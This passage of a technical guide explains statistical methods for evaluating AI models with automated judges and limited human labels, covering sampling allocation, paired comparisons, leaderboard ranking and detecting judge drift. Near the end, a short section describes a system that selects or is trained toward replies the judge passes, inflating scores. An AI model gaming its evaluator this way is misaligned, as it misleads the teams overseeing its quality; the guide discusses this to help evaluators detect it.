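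In the running example, grouping outputs by the judge's verdict has almost no benefit. People pass 82% of the outputs that the judge passes and 18% of those that it fails, so their labels vary about equally in both groups and the best allocation is close to a random sample. The tuned correction also already uses the verdicts.

The result is different when failures are rare. Take the same sensitivity of 90% and specificity of 70%, but a failure rate of 2%. The judge fails 11.2% of outputs, and 12.5% of those are truly bad. Among the outputs it passes, only 0.7% are bad. The best allocation gives a third of the labels to the small group that the judge failed. With 200 labels and a very large judge-only set:

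| Method | Labels on outputs the judge failed | Standard error | Equivalent number of random human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, people alone | 22 | 0.99 points | 200 |
| Random sample, tuned correction | 22 | 0.95 points | 215 |
| Best allocation by verdict | 67 | 0.78 points | 325 |

Using this judge saves 7% of the labels with a random sample and 38% with the best allocation. The theorem of Dorner and colleagues assumes a random sample, so it applies within each group but not to the overall result.

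One study tested how much a judge helps within groups by treating the 57 subjects of MMLU as strata. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the saving in human labels varied between subjects but was below half in all of them. When those two models judged GPT-4, the saving exceeded half in 6 subjects with one judge and in 1 subject with the other. These figures exclude any saving from stratified sampling itself.

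In the rare-failure example, people would find failures in about 4.6% of the 200 labelled outputs, more than twice the true rate. The team needs the weights to correct this figure, and it can't calculate them unless it records how it drew the sample. A team that labels only outputs the judge marked as failures has a worse problem, because weights can't correct for outputs that had no chance of selection. It would find failures amounting to 1.4% of all outputs and miss the other 0.6%, however many labels it collected.

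Too few labels in the safer group can have nearly the same effect. If people label 133 outputs that the judge passed, there is a 41% chance that they will find no failures. The usual formula would then treat the group as having none, although by the exact one-sided limit its failure rate could be as high as 2.2%. A team making a safety claim should use exact limits within each group, even though this loses some precision.

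### Labelling where the judge is unsure

Instead of forming groups, a team can give each output its own probability of receiving a human label. This approach, called active inference, spends more labels where the judge is likely to be wrong:

1. Estimate how often the judge errs on outputs like this one, for example from its stated confidence or from a model trained on pilot labels.
2. Make each output's selection probability proportional to the square root of that error rate, scaled so that the probabilities add up to the number of labels the team can afford.
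3. Select outputs at random with these probabilities, and record them.
4. Divide each human-minus-judge difference by the output's selection probability, add up the results and divide by the total number of outputs. Add this to the judge's average over all outputs.

Dividing each labeled output's contribution by its probability of selection keeps the estimate unbiased, because an output with a 10% chance of selection then counts as ten outputs and one with a 50% chance counts as two.

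Suppose a judge is wrong on 4% of one half of 2,000 outputs and 32% of the other half, so its overall agreement is 82%, as in the running example. With about 200 labels, the method labels about 52 outputs from the easy half and 148 from the hard half. The margin is ±5.4 points, compared with ±6.0 when every output is equally likely to be labeled. Matching ±5.4 with equal probabilities would take 246 labels.

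The method depends on the judge's confidence being informative. If the judge is actually worse on the outputs it is sure about, the team labels the wrong half. A simple protection is to average the chosen probabilities with equal ones:

| Selection probabilities | Margin if confidence is informative | Margin if it points the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | ±6.0 points | ±6.0 points |
| Based on expected error | ±5.4 points | ±7.9 points |
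| Average of the two | ±5.6 points | ±6.7 points |

When the confidence is misleading, the unprotected version is less precise than ignoring the judge, which would give ±6.8 points. Averaging the two keeps about two thirds of the gain and avoids most of the loss.

Averaging also prevents very small selection probabilities. Suppose a judge is so confident about an output that the output has only a 0.5% chance of being selected. If people label it and find that the judge was wrong, it counts as 200 outputs and moves the score by ten points. If the sample includes no such output, the interval doesn't reflect these errors. With the averaged probabilities, every output has at least a 5% chance of being selected, so a single error can move the score by at most one point.

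If the team loses the probabilities, it can't average the differences instead. In this example, the judge errs on about 25% of the labelled outputs but 18% of all outputs, so an unweighted correction would usually be too large.

### Splitting labels between good and bad outputs

For the error-rate correction, Lee and colleagues propose dividing the labelled sample between truly good and truly bad outputs so that the interval is as short as possible. From their variance formula, the best ratio is

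bad : good = (1 − θ) × √( spec × (1 − spec) ) : θ × √( sens × (1 − sens) )

In the running example, this means labeling 94 bad and 106 good outputs instead of the 80 and 120 in the random sample. The margin of the simple interval would fall only from ±9.1 to ±9.0 points.

The best split is often very unequal. At a true rate of 95%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the best split is 185 good outputs and 15 bad ones, because errors in the sensitivity matter most when nearly all outputs are good. With 100 of each, the labels' contribution to the variance would be about 70% higher.

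A team usually can't choose this split directly, because it doesn't know which outputs are good until people have labelled them. It can if it already has a large pool of labelled outputs from the same population and only needs to run the judge on some of them. The error-rate correction can use a sample chosen this way without weights, but the difference correction needs the sampling rates.

### Dividing the budget between people and the judge

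So far the judge's verdicts have been free. When they are not, the team has to decide how many to buy. Chen and colleagues credit Broska and colleagues (2025) with working out this trade-off for the tuned correction. If the judge scores every output and people label some of them, the variance splits into two parts:

variance = V × (1 − squared correlation) / m + V × squared correlation / (m + n)

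More human labels reduce both parts, while more judge verdicts reduce only the second. For a fixed budget, the best share of outputs to label is

m / (m + n) = √( (price of a verdict / price of a label) × (1 − squared correlation) / squared correlation )

Suppose a label costs $2 and a verdict costs 2 cents. With the judge from the running example, people should label √(0.01 × 0.615 / 0.385) ≈ 13% of the outputs. A budget of $400 then buys 185 labels and 1,466 verdicts, which give a margin of ±5.7 points. Spending the whole budget on labels buys 200 of them and gives a margin of ±6.8 points. Reaching ±5.7 points with labels alone would cost about $558, so using the judge saves 28%, compared with 38.5% if verdicts were free.

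An expensive judge may not be worth using. The judge in the running example is worth using only if a verdict costs less than about 12% of what a human label costs. At a squared correlation of 0.1, which is typical of the translation results, the limit is 2.6%. Strong judges that read long agent runs could exceed it, especially if the human label comes from a quick check of the final result.

A team can combine this calculation with unequal selection probabilities. When some outputs take longer to label than others, the best selection probability for each output is proportional to the expected size of the judge's error divided by the square root of the labelling time. A transcript that takes four times as long to label as another should have half the chance of selection if the judge is equally likely to be wrong about both.

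The recorded probabilities have to match each output's actual chance of being labeled. If annotators leave the longest transcripts until last and the money runs out, those transcripts had no real chance of a label, regardless of their planned probability. If annotators instead work through the selected outputs in random order, the unfinished ones are a random subset, and the team can lower all the recorded probabilities by the same factor.

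## Comparing and ranking models

Teams usually evaluate a model to compare it with another, for example to decide whether a new version should replace the current one. Separate confidence intervals for the two scores aren't enough for this comparison, because the uncertainty of the difference depends on whether both models answered the same prompts. A judge that errs differently on the two models can also give them different scores when they perform equally well.

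### Using the same prompts for both models

Suppose models A and B answer the same prompts, and people would pass both outputs on 50% of prompts, only A's on 12%, only B's on 8%, and neither on 30%. People would then pass 62% of A's outputs and 58% of B's.

For each prompt, the team subtracts B's score from A's, which gives 1, 0 or −1. These differences average 4 points, and their variance is 0.20 − 0.04² ≈ 0.198. If each model had answered its own set of prompts, the separate variances would add up to 0.62 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.42 ≈ 0.479. Pairing removes more than half of this variance because both models tend to fail on hard prompts, and effects shared by both scores cancel in the difference.

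The number of labelled prompts for 80% power follows from the same formula as for a single score:

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance of the differences / gap²

| Design | Labelled prompts to detect a 4-point gap | Human labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts for each model | 2,350 per model | 4,700 |
| Same prompts for both | 974 | 1,948 |
| Same prompts, plus a judge whose differences correlate 0.5 with people's | 730 | 1,460 |

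With 974 prompts, the separate 95% intervals would typically be 59% to 65% for A and 55% to 61% for B. The paired interval for the difference runs from 1.2 to 6.8 points. It excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap, which readers often take to mean that the models could be equally good. With 200 prompts, the paired interval is ±6 points, and the test would detect the 4-point gap only about a quarter of the time.

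A reader who has only the two published standard errors can't tell how much pairing would help. Miller therefore recommends publishing the correlation between the models' scores as well, because

paired SE = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation )

In the example, the correlation is 0.59. If the prompts come in groups, the clustered formula applies to the differences.

Sampling several answers per prompt also makes a comparison more precise. In one of Miller's examples with 198 questions, sampling ten answers from each model instead of one reduces the smallest reliably detectable gap from 13.2 to 7.5 points. But if people have to label every answer, sampling one answer per model on 1,980 questions would require the same number of labels and reduce the gap to 4.2 points.

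### Adding a judge to a paired comparison

The tuned difference correction works on paired differences in the same way as on single scores. The judge scores both models' outputs on every prompt, and people score both on the labelled prompts. The estimate is

corrected gap = average human difference + w × (average judge difference in the judge-only set − average judge difference in the labelled sample)

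Suppose that on 200 labelled prompts people favour A on 24 and B on 16, a gap of 4 points. The judge favours A on 31 of these prompts and B on 21, a gap of 5 points. On another 1,800 prompts, the judge's gap is 2 points, so the labelled prompts seem to suit A slightly better than the others do. If the judge and people favour the same model on 24 prompts and opposite models on one, their differences have a correlation of 0.5, and the best weight for the judge's correction is about 0.39. The corrected gap is 4 + 0.39 × (2 − 5) ≈ 2.8 points, with a margin of ±5.4 points.

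A constant preference for one model does no harm here, because it adds the same amount to both of the judge's averages.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* tested this estimator on six sets of machine translations with human ratings. Uncorrected intervals from a GPT-4-based judge contained the true difference in human ratings about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from human ratings alone.

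The researchers also calculated how much the variance rises when the two systems translate different texts:

| Dataset | Extra variance without pairing, people alone | Extra variance without pairing, with an automatic metric |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2022 | 128% | 111% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | 181% | 167% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | 128% | 102% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | 16% | 11% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | 18% | 12% |
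| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | 56% | 33% |

An increase of 128% means that the unpaired design needs 2.28 times as many labelled texts per system as the paired design. Pairing helped in at least 92% of cases on every dataset, but the size of the gain varied widely. The three datasets with the largest gains all had annotators mark individual errors, while the 2023 datasets used overall ratings. Noise in overall ratings may explain part of this difference, because random rating errors don't cancel when one system's score is subtracted from another's. However, the datasets also differ in language and year.

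The benefits of pairing and of using a metric partly overlap. Averaged over metrics and system pairs, the correlation with human ratings of a single system was between 0.27 and 0.43, but the correlation with human differences between systems was only 0.17 to 0.25. A likely reason is that a metric recognises difficult texts more easily than it recognises the better of two translations, and pairing has already removed the effect of difficulty. A team should therefore estimate its label savings from how well the judge's score differences between models match human differences, not from the judge's agreement with people on one model. When samples are small, the permutation test is safer than the usual normal test.

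### Correcting both models with one model's error rates

The paired estimator needs human labels for both models. A team that already has 200 labelled outputs from its current model may not want to pay for another 200 each time a new model appears. The error-rate correction seems to let the team reuse its existing labels, because sensitivity and specificity are properties of the judge. Lee and colleagues showed that the correction stays valid on new data if the judge's verdict depends only on whether an output is truly good.

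Judges also respond to an answer's position, its length and the model family it comes from. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) lists these among the documented influences and proposes a way to recalibrate judges across many such groups at once. If two models' answers differ in any of these respects, the judge's error rates can differ between the models too.

Suppose models A and B both have a true rate of 60%. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 on A and 0.6 on B, perhaps because B's bad answers are more fluent.

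| | Model A | Model B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Raw judge score | 66% | 70% | 4 points |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 60% | 66.7% | 6.7 points |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The shared correction makes the false gap larger. With 1,800 judge scores per model and the usual 200 labels from A, the 95% interval for the gap would run from about 1 to 12 points, so the team would conclude that B is better.

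The reason is the division by Youden's J. If a judge has the same error rates on both models, its raw scores differ by J times the true gap, so the correction has to divide by J:

corrected gap = (raw score of B − raw score of A) / J

This formula also divides any part of the raw gap that comes from the judge. At a true rate of θ, B's raw score exceeds the score that A's error rates would predict by θ × Δsens − (1 − θ) × Δspec, where each Δ is the judge's value on B minus its value on A. The error in B's corrected rate is therefore

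( θ × Δsens − (1 − θ) × Δspec ) / J

In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.1 / 0.6, or 6.7 points. The same 4-point excess would become 13 points with a J of 0.3 and 40 points with a J of 0.1.

The tuned difference correction has the same problem if only A has labels. It would add w times the gap between the raw scores to A's human pass rate. Even if the judge has the same error rates on both models, only a weight of 1/J recovers the true gap, and Fiedler shows that with this weight the estimate equals the error-rate correction.

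### How shared calibration reversed a result

Fiedler simulated two models with a true gap of 5 points and a judge whose sensitivity equaled its specificity on each model. When J differed by only 0.05 between the models, intervals from shared calibration contained the true gap too rarely even with a moderately good judge, and coverage fell further with worse judges. When J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, shared calibration gave more bias and lower coverage than the raw scores. Measuring error rates separately for each model removed much of the bias but gave wide intervals. The tuned difference correction, which used labels from both models, kept coverage close to 95% throughout.

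Fiedler then compared two real models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct option. The answer key took the place of human labels. The shared correction used labels only from Qwen, while the tuned correction split the same number of labels between the models. The gaps below are Gemma 3 minus Qwen, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets:

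| Subject and judge | J on Gemma 3 | J on Qwen | True gap | Raw gap | Shared error-rate correction | Tuned correction, labels from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 | +0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 (−10.6 to −1.0) | −0.8 (−8.3 to +6.0) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) |
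| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 | +4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but both judges' raw scores put it well behind Qwen. The shared correction made the error about 2.2 times as large with Mistral Large as the judge and 1.6 times as large with Gemma 4. The judges passed 98% to 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. By the formula above, such differences between the two models account for about 46 of the 52 points of error in Gemma 3's corrected score when Mistral Large is the judge.

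The judge, Gemma 4, rejected far more of Gemma 3's correct answers than of Qwen's. The direction of this difference would have been hard to guess, because Gemma 3 and Gemma 4 belong to the same family, and a judge that favours its own family should have helped Gemma 3.

The tuned correction ranked the right model first in biology but overstated the lead, and one of the correction's two intervals missed the true gap. The lead may be overstated because Gemma 3 happened to do unusually well on the labelled questions, which the correction relies on almost entirely when the judges are this weak. The estimates for both judges used the same labels, which would explain why both are too high by a similar amount.

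Sometimes the raw comparison is right by luck. On law questions, Mistral Large as the judge passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, although only 33% and 31% were correct. The raw gap of 2.5 points almost matched the true gap of 2.6 because the two errors nearly cancelled. With Gemma 4 as the judge, Qwen scored 4.0 points higher than Gemma 3 on the same questions.

#### Checking whether the judge treats both models alike

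Fiedler proposes checking J on each model before trusting any corrected comparison, and reporting the difference in J between models with a confidence interval. Corrected scores will be unstable if J is low. If the interval lies far from zero, as it does in biology, it rules out shared calibration.

An interval that contains zero doesn't justify shared calibration, because it may also contain differences large enough to matter. For Mistral Large in mathematics, the interval for the difference in J ran from −0.25 to +0.02. The shared correction still produced a clear lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

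A judge can also have the same J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) on two models but different error rates. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.9 and its specificity 0.7 on A, while both are 0.8 on B, so that J is 0.6 for each model. If both models have a true rate of 60%, their raw scores are 66% and 56%, and correcting both with A's error rates produces a false gap of 16.7 points. In Fiedler's engineering questions with Mistral Large, the interval for the difference in J included zero, but specificity was clearly lower on Gemma 3 (0.64 against 0.80). Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 3 ahead by 20.8 points when its true lead was 1.2. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, as well as J.

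These checks require most of the labels that shared calibration was supposed to save. Suppose people label 200 outputs from each model, and the judge's estimated error rates are the same for both models, at 0.9 and 0.7. Sampling error in those estimates could still produce a false gap of about 12 points in either direction. If the same 400 labels covered both models' answers to 200 shared prompts, they would measure the gap directly, to within 6 points in the earlier example. Shared calibration makes sense mainly when a team expects to compare many similar models and can use one large check for all of them.

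### Win rates

People and judges can compare two outputs side by side and choose the better one, instead of scoring each output separately. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins, and the same corrections apply to it as to a pass rate. Judges can favour an answer because of its position, so the team should randomise which output comes first.

*Bayesian Calibration of Win Rate Estimation with LLM Evaluators* (2024) builds a probability distribution for the true win rate:

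1. For each judge, use its counts to form Beta distributions for three quantities: the win rate it reports, how often it is right when people prefer A, and how often it is right when they prefer B.
2. Draw a value from each distribution and put the three into the error-rate correction.
3. Repeat many times, pool the results from all judges and smooth them into one distribution.

This method includes the uncertainty in the judge's error rates in the result, and a team can add earlier knowledge about a judge to the starting distributions. But it still divides by J, and with the counts from the running example and no earlier knowledge, the middle 95% of the draws would span about 18 points, as wide as the interval from the ordinary error-rate correction. Pooling several judges protects against one badly measured judge, but an uninformative judge widens the pooled distribution. If the labelled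 comparisons come from other pairs of models, the method has all the risks of shared calibration.

### Ranking many models

A leaderboard that lists ten models from first to tenth does not show how many of those positions are uncertain. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) instead give each model a range of possible ranks. They use the tuned difference correction to estimate each model's win rate against a randomly chosen opponent and the correlations between these estimates. They then construct an ellipsoid that, in large samples, contains all the true win rates at once with 95% probability.

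A model ranks above another with confidence only if its win rate is higher at every point in this region. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models that rank above it with confidence, and its worst is the total number of models minus the number that rank below it with confidence. In tests on Chatbot Arena votes with GPT-3.5, Claude 3 and GPT-4 as judges, the ranges between these two ranks contained the true human ranks more often than ranges built from judge verdicts alone.

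#### Allowing for many comparisons

A joint region is necessary because ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good and the team tested each pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false winner would be over 60%. A stricter threshold prevents this but requires more labels. The table shows what it takes to detect the 4-point gap from the beginning of this section with 80% power, using human labels alone:

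| Comparisons covered by the 5% error limit | Gap needed, in standard errors | Labelled prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One pair chosen in advance | 1.96 | 974 |
| One new model against nine others | 2.77 | 1,620 |
| All 45 pairs, using the largest difference | 3.16 | 1,990 |
| All 45 pairs, dividing 5% by 45 | 3.26 | 2,090 |
| All 45 pairs, using the ellipsoid | 4.28 | 3,250 |

The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, and the second row also uses it. The method in the third row calculates how large the largest of the 45 differences would be by chance if all the models were equal, and uses that as the threshold. It needs slightly fewer labels because it accounts for the overlap between pairs. The ellipsoid needs the most labels because it covers every combination of the win rates, while a ranking needs only the differences between pairs.

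The easiest way to reduce false positives from multiple comparisons is to make fewer comparisons. A team that only wants to know whether its new model beats the current one should specify that pair before seeing the results. If it waits until after seeing the results and picks the two models whose scores differ most, the significance threshold for a single comparison no longer applies.

#### Comparisons that depend on earlier votes

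Leaderboard sites often show users more comparisons between top models, new models or models with similar scores, and adjust these choices as votes arrive. Even with this targeting, human votes can leave a ranking very uncertain. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites an October 2026 snapshot of Arena's mathematics leaderboard, where the top model's possible ranks ran from 1 to 29.

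The usual corrections also fail when comparisons are targeted, because they assume that people label a random sample. Many leaderboards turn votes into Bradley–Terry scores, which give each model a single strength and predict the winner of a pair from the difference in strength. Real preferences rarely fit that pattern exactly, so the scores depend on which pairs voters saw most often, and collecting more votes doesn't fix this.

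Sargent and colleagues weight each vote by one over the probability that the site chose that pair of models, much as in active inference. Their method, PP-Rank, then adds a judge's verdicts on prompts without votes and weights the judge by how much it helps. Its intervals use the largest difference so that they cover all pairs at once.

They tested it on responses from ten models, with 10,000 votes and 30,000 further prompts that only the judge scored. The table gives the lowest coverage of nominal 90% intervals among the 45 pairs:

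| How the site chose pairs | Votes without weights | Ordinary tuned correction | Judge alone | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 0% | 0% | 88% |
| Modelled on Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 17% | 0% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule, nearly even here | 88% | 86% | 0% | 87% |

The ordinary tuned correction probably does worse than unweighted votes because the labelled comparisons overrepresent strong models. This makes the judge's average on the labelled comparisons systematically different from its average on the unlabelled ones, but the correction treats the difference as due to chance.

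Targeting is still worthwhile if the site records the probability of choosing each pair. Random pairs identified the best of the ten models with confidence in 38% of runs, compared with 52% for targeted pairs. Adding the judge to targeted pairs raised the rate to 74%. The "human" votes in these experiments came from a reward model, which scores responses automatically, so the judge could help more or less with real voters. The coverage failures are more likely to also occur with real voters, because they come from the choice of pairs.

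A site can collect fewer human votes on some pairs of models, but it can't phase them out. Sargent and colleagues prove that if the probability of showing a pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimator can measure that pair's win rate with the usual precision. This is true even with a good judge, because people's individual preferences are noisy.

#### Rankings by category and models without labels

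A team may also want separate rankings for coding, summarising and other tasks, which leaves few human labels for each. In *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026) pool information across categories. They assume that each rating depends on how good the model is at a small number of skills, how much the prompt demands each skill and how much the rater values it. They estimate the models' skills and the prompts' demands from plentiful judge scores, then use a small set of human labels only to estimate how much people value each skill.

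With as little as 10% of the human labels, the method from Maia Polo and colleagues recovered rankings by category and found significant differences between models on individual prompts. Its standard confidence intervals treat the profiles learned from the judges as exact, so the researchers also offer a bootstrap that includes the uncertainty in those profiles. Both the standard intervals and the bootstrap have versions that cover many comparisons at once.

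The method also accurately predicted the average human scores of models for which it had no human labels. These predictions can help researchers choose which new models to evaluate with human raters, but they rely on an assumption similar to shared calibration. If the judges overrate some feature of a new model's outputs that earlier models' outputs lacked, the predicted score can be too high, and only human labels on the new model's outputs would reveal the error.

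## When an old labelled sample can be reused

A team that evaluates the same system every month would prefer to pay for human labels once and use those first 200 labels to correct each new batch. Once the system, its prompts or the judge changes, the old sample no longer meets Chen and colleagues' random-sampling condition, because all its labels come from before the change. A correction can still give the right answer if the quantity it takes from the old sample hasn't changed.

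### What has to stay the same

The error-rate correction uses the judge's sensitivity and specificity from the old sample. The difference correction uses the average human-minus-judge difference, which is −6 points in the running example. The tuned version also relies on the old sample's human pass rate of 60%.

The table applies these old figures to two later batches, ignoring random variation. In the first batch, the true rate falls to 40% and the judge's error rates stay the same, so the raw score is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 54%. In the second, the true rate stays at 60% but sensitivity falls from 0.9 to 0.8, so the raw score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60%.

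| Method | True rate falls to 40% | Sensitivity falls to 0.8, true rate still 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 54% | 60% |
| Error-rate correction | 40% | 50% |
| Difference correction | 48% | 54% |
| Tuned difference correction | 53% | 57% |

When only the true rate changes, the error-rate correction is exact, and the tuned correction, normally the most precise, is the furthest off of the three corrections. When the judge changes, the tuned correction is the closest and the error-rate correction is the furthest off. The uncorrected score is right in that case because the judge's two kinds of error happen to cancel.

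The corrections differ only in the weight w that they give to the change in the judge's pass rate: 1/J, 1 and 0.58 respectively. The error in the result is therefore

(1 − w × J) × (old true rate − new true rate) + w × (change in the raw score caused by the judge)

A weight of 1/J removes the first term but magnifies the second, while a small weight shrinks the second but leaves most of the first. The choice of correction therefore depends on whether the system or the judge is more likely to have changed, which can't be determined from the raw scores. For example, a drop in the raw score from 66% to 60% could mean that the true rate fell to 50% or that the judge became stricter.

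### Are the judge's error rates stable?

Human labels are expensive, so teams collect them in advance and reuse them as new batches of outputs arrive, and the quality of those batches varies. Lee and colleagues argue that, because the judge and its prompt stay the same, it is reasonable to assume that the judge treats good and bad outputs as before. In Lee and colleagues' simulation, the new batch had a true rate of 50% and the labelled sample's rate ranged from 25% to 75%. The error-rate correction stayed unbiased, but the difference correction and the averages by verdict did not. For the judge in the running example, the formula above gives the difference correction a bias of 10 points at each end of that range, in opposite directions.

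Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, confirmed this on 9,999 real preference comparisons from Chatbot Arena. They changed the share of comparisons won by one side in the labelled sample from about half to 30% or 70%. The error-rate correction's average bias stayed below 0.7 points. Their own method, which converts judge scores into expected human labels, was off by 14 points at both extremes. But when the samples matched, its typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for the error-rate correction.

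Neither test checks whether error rates are stable. The simulation holds them fixed, and resampling comparisons by their human label changes the mix of good and bad cases but not the cases. A real system can also get worse because all its outputs decline a little, which leaves more of the good ones close to the borderline.

Medical researchers call this problem the spectrum effect. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* models a disease as a high value on a continuous scale and lowers its prevalence by shifting everyone's values down. This lowers the test's sensitivity and raises its specificity, and both vary by about 30%.

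Suppose the same model holds in the running example: quality follows a bell curve, people pass everything above a fixed line, and the judge applies its own line to a noisy reading of the same quality. If the whole curve shifts down until the true pass rate is 40%, sensitivity falls to about 0.87, specificity rises to 0.76, and the raw score is 49.5%. Correcting that score with the old error rates gives 32.5%, while subtracting the old difference gives 43.5%, which is closer to the truth. Whether the error-rate correction is better therefore depends on why the pass rate changed, as well as on the judge.

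New kinds of prompts can change the error rates much more. Fiedler found that the same judge had very different values of J in mathematics and biology. Landesberg and Narayan measured an average J of 0.41 on chatbot preferences and 0.05 on code correctness.

Error rates can also change when the prompts are identical, if a system starts to answer them differently. Landesberg and Narayan fitted their conversion to one configuration of Llama 3.3 70B and reused it on four others, with GPT-5's scores in place of human labels. It passed their check for a rerun of the same configuration, a revised system prompt and a larger model. For a system told to give unhelpful, confusing answers, it overestimated quality by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. That system is an extreme case, and the other three are more typical of routine updates. But the conversion would also overestimate the quality of a new version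 whose bad answers are unusually persuasive.

### When the judge is updated

If a provider replaces the model behind a judge, or a colleague edits the judge's prompt, the team can still use the old labelled outputs by running the new judge on them. As Fiedler notes, this requires no new human labels. It gives the new judge's error rates on the old outputs, which is enough if the system being evaluated and its prompts haven't changed.

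An update to the judge can be hard to notice. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) proposes regularly re-scoring a fixed set of human-labelled "anchor" outputs. Changes to the system being evaluated can't affect these outputs, so if the gap between judge and human scores moves, the judge has changed.

Li tested this on ratings of assistant answers and of summaries. Replacing Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge raised most average scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. A stricter prompt for the original judge lowered the overall score of summaries by 0.23. Each test stream had 1,200 outputs, with the change after the first 300. The table shows how often the method noticed the new model:

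| Anchor outputs | Judge re-scores an anchor | Detected, assistant answers | Detected, summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Every 20 outputs | 7% | 7% |
| 150 | Every 8 outputs | 62% | 38% |
| 200 | Every 5 outputs | 100% | 83% |

The larger anchor sets were also re-scored more often. After the change, they were re-scored about 180 times in the last row, compared with 45 in the first. A team with few anchors may therefore gain a good deal just by re-scoring them more often.

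When an ordinary 5% test on a moving window was repeated after every re-score, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the answer streams and 67% of the summary streams in which nothing had changed. Li's method instead treats the evidence as a series of bets that the gap has moved. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and a fair bet has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying its stake by 100. Five rating criteria and two directions make ten bets, so raising an alarm only when one of them reaches 100 times its stake keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 10%, however long the monitoring lasts. The observed false-alarm rate was 3%.

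When the main score also falls, the team needs to know whether the system or the judge caused the drop. Under Li's rule, the team attributes it to the system only if no anchor alarm occurs within 300 outputs. The rule correctly identified the stricter prompt in 110 of 120 runs on answers and in all 120 on summaries. However, because anchors never change, they can't show that an unchanged judge is making new mistakes on new kinds of outputs.

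### When the team has used the sample too often

Labels that a team has used to tune the judge's prompt make the judge look more accurate than it is, and the error grows with every reuse. In the earlier example, trying 100 prompts instead of 20 would raise the highest measured agreement from about 85% to about 87%, although the true agreement is 80%.

A tuned prompt can also fit the old outputs too closely. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, repeatedly tuned judges on human ratings of shopping-chatbot conversations, then abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-rated conversations. In one set of runs with GPT-5.4-nano, rewriting the rubric had cut the judge's average error by 58% compared with the original prompt before the change. Right after the change, the tuned judge's error was 12% larger than the original prompt's. With further tuning, it was 25% smaller by the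 end. All twelve tuning set-ups lost some of their advantage at first. The judges received accurate human ratings immediately, so recovery would probably take longer in practice.

Even if a team never tunes its judge, correcting twelve monthly scores with the same 200 labels gives all twelve the same sampling error, so one unlucky sample can make most of the confidence intervals miss the true rate. The difference correction also understates trends, because it subtracts the same six points each month, which leaves the raw trend unchanged. In the first example above, a 20-point fall in the true rate would appear as a 12-point fall.

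### When the system is optimised against the judge

Suppose the support model now generates several replies to each prompt and sends one that the judge passes. The raw score rises to 100%. In the old sample, people passed 108 of the 132 outputs that the judge passed, so the true pass rate of the selected replies is at most about 82%. Subtracting the old difference between the judge's and people's pass rates gives 94%, and correcting with the judge's old error rates gives an impossible 117%. The system has improved, but the judge's specificity on the selected replies is zero because it passed all the bad ones.

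Training a model to raise the judge's score tends to have the same effect, though it is usually harder to notice. Warning signs are a raw score that rises while complaints or other independent measures don't change, and a corrected score near or above 100%. Using a different judge for the final evaluation helps only to the extent that the two judges make different mistakes.

### How many new labels a check needs

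The table gives the smallest check that would detect each change with 80% power at the 5% level, when the old sample has 200 labels:

| What may have changed | Sign to look for | Size of the shift | Smallest check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, output style or model | New topics, or a changed length or judge pass rate within a topic | 15 points in the average difference | 90 new labels |
| The same | The same | 10 points in the average difference | 445 new labels |
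| Judge model or prompt | Changed verdicts on stored outputs | 6 points in the judge's pass rate | 300 stored outputs re-scored, no new labels |
| Prompt tuned on the sample | Higher agreement on old labels than on new ones | Agreement of 80% instead of 90% | 195 new labels |
| System selects replies with the judge | Raw score near 100% | 12 points in the average difference | 155 new labels |

The figure for re-scoring allows for 8% of verdicts flipping by chance, in line with what Sun and colleagues saw when they reran a judge. The other figures are large because the old average is uncertain too. With only 200 old labels, a test of the average difference can't reliably detect a shift below about eight points, however many new labels the team collects. The fall in sensitivity from 0.9 to 0.8 moves the average by only six points. Comparing sensitivity directly would detect it, but would take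 about 300 new outputs that people pass, which means labelling roughly 500 outputs.

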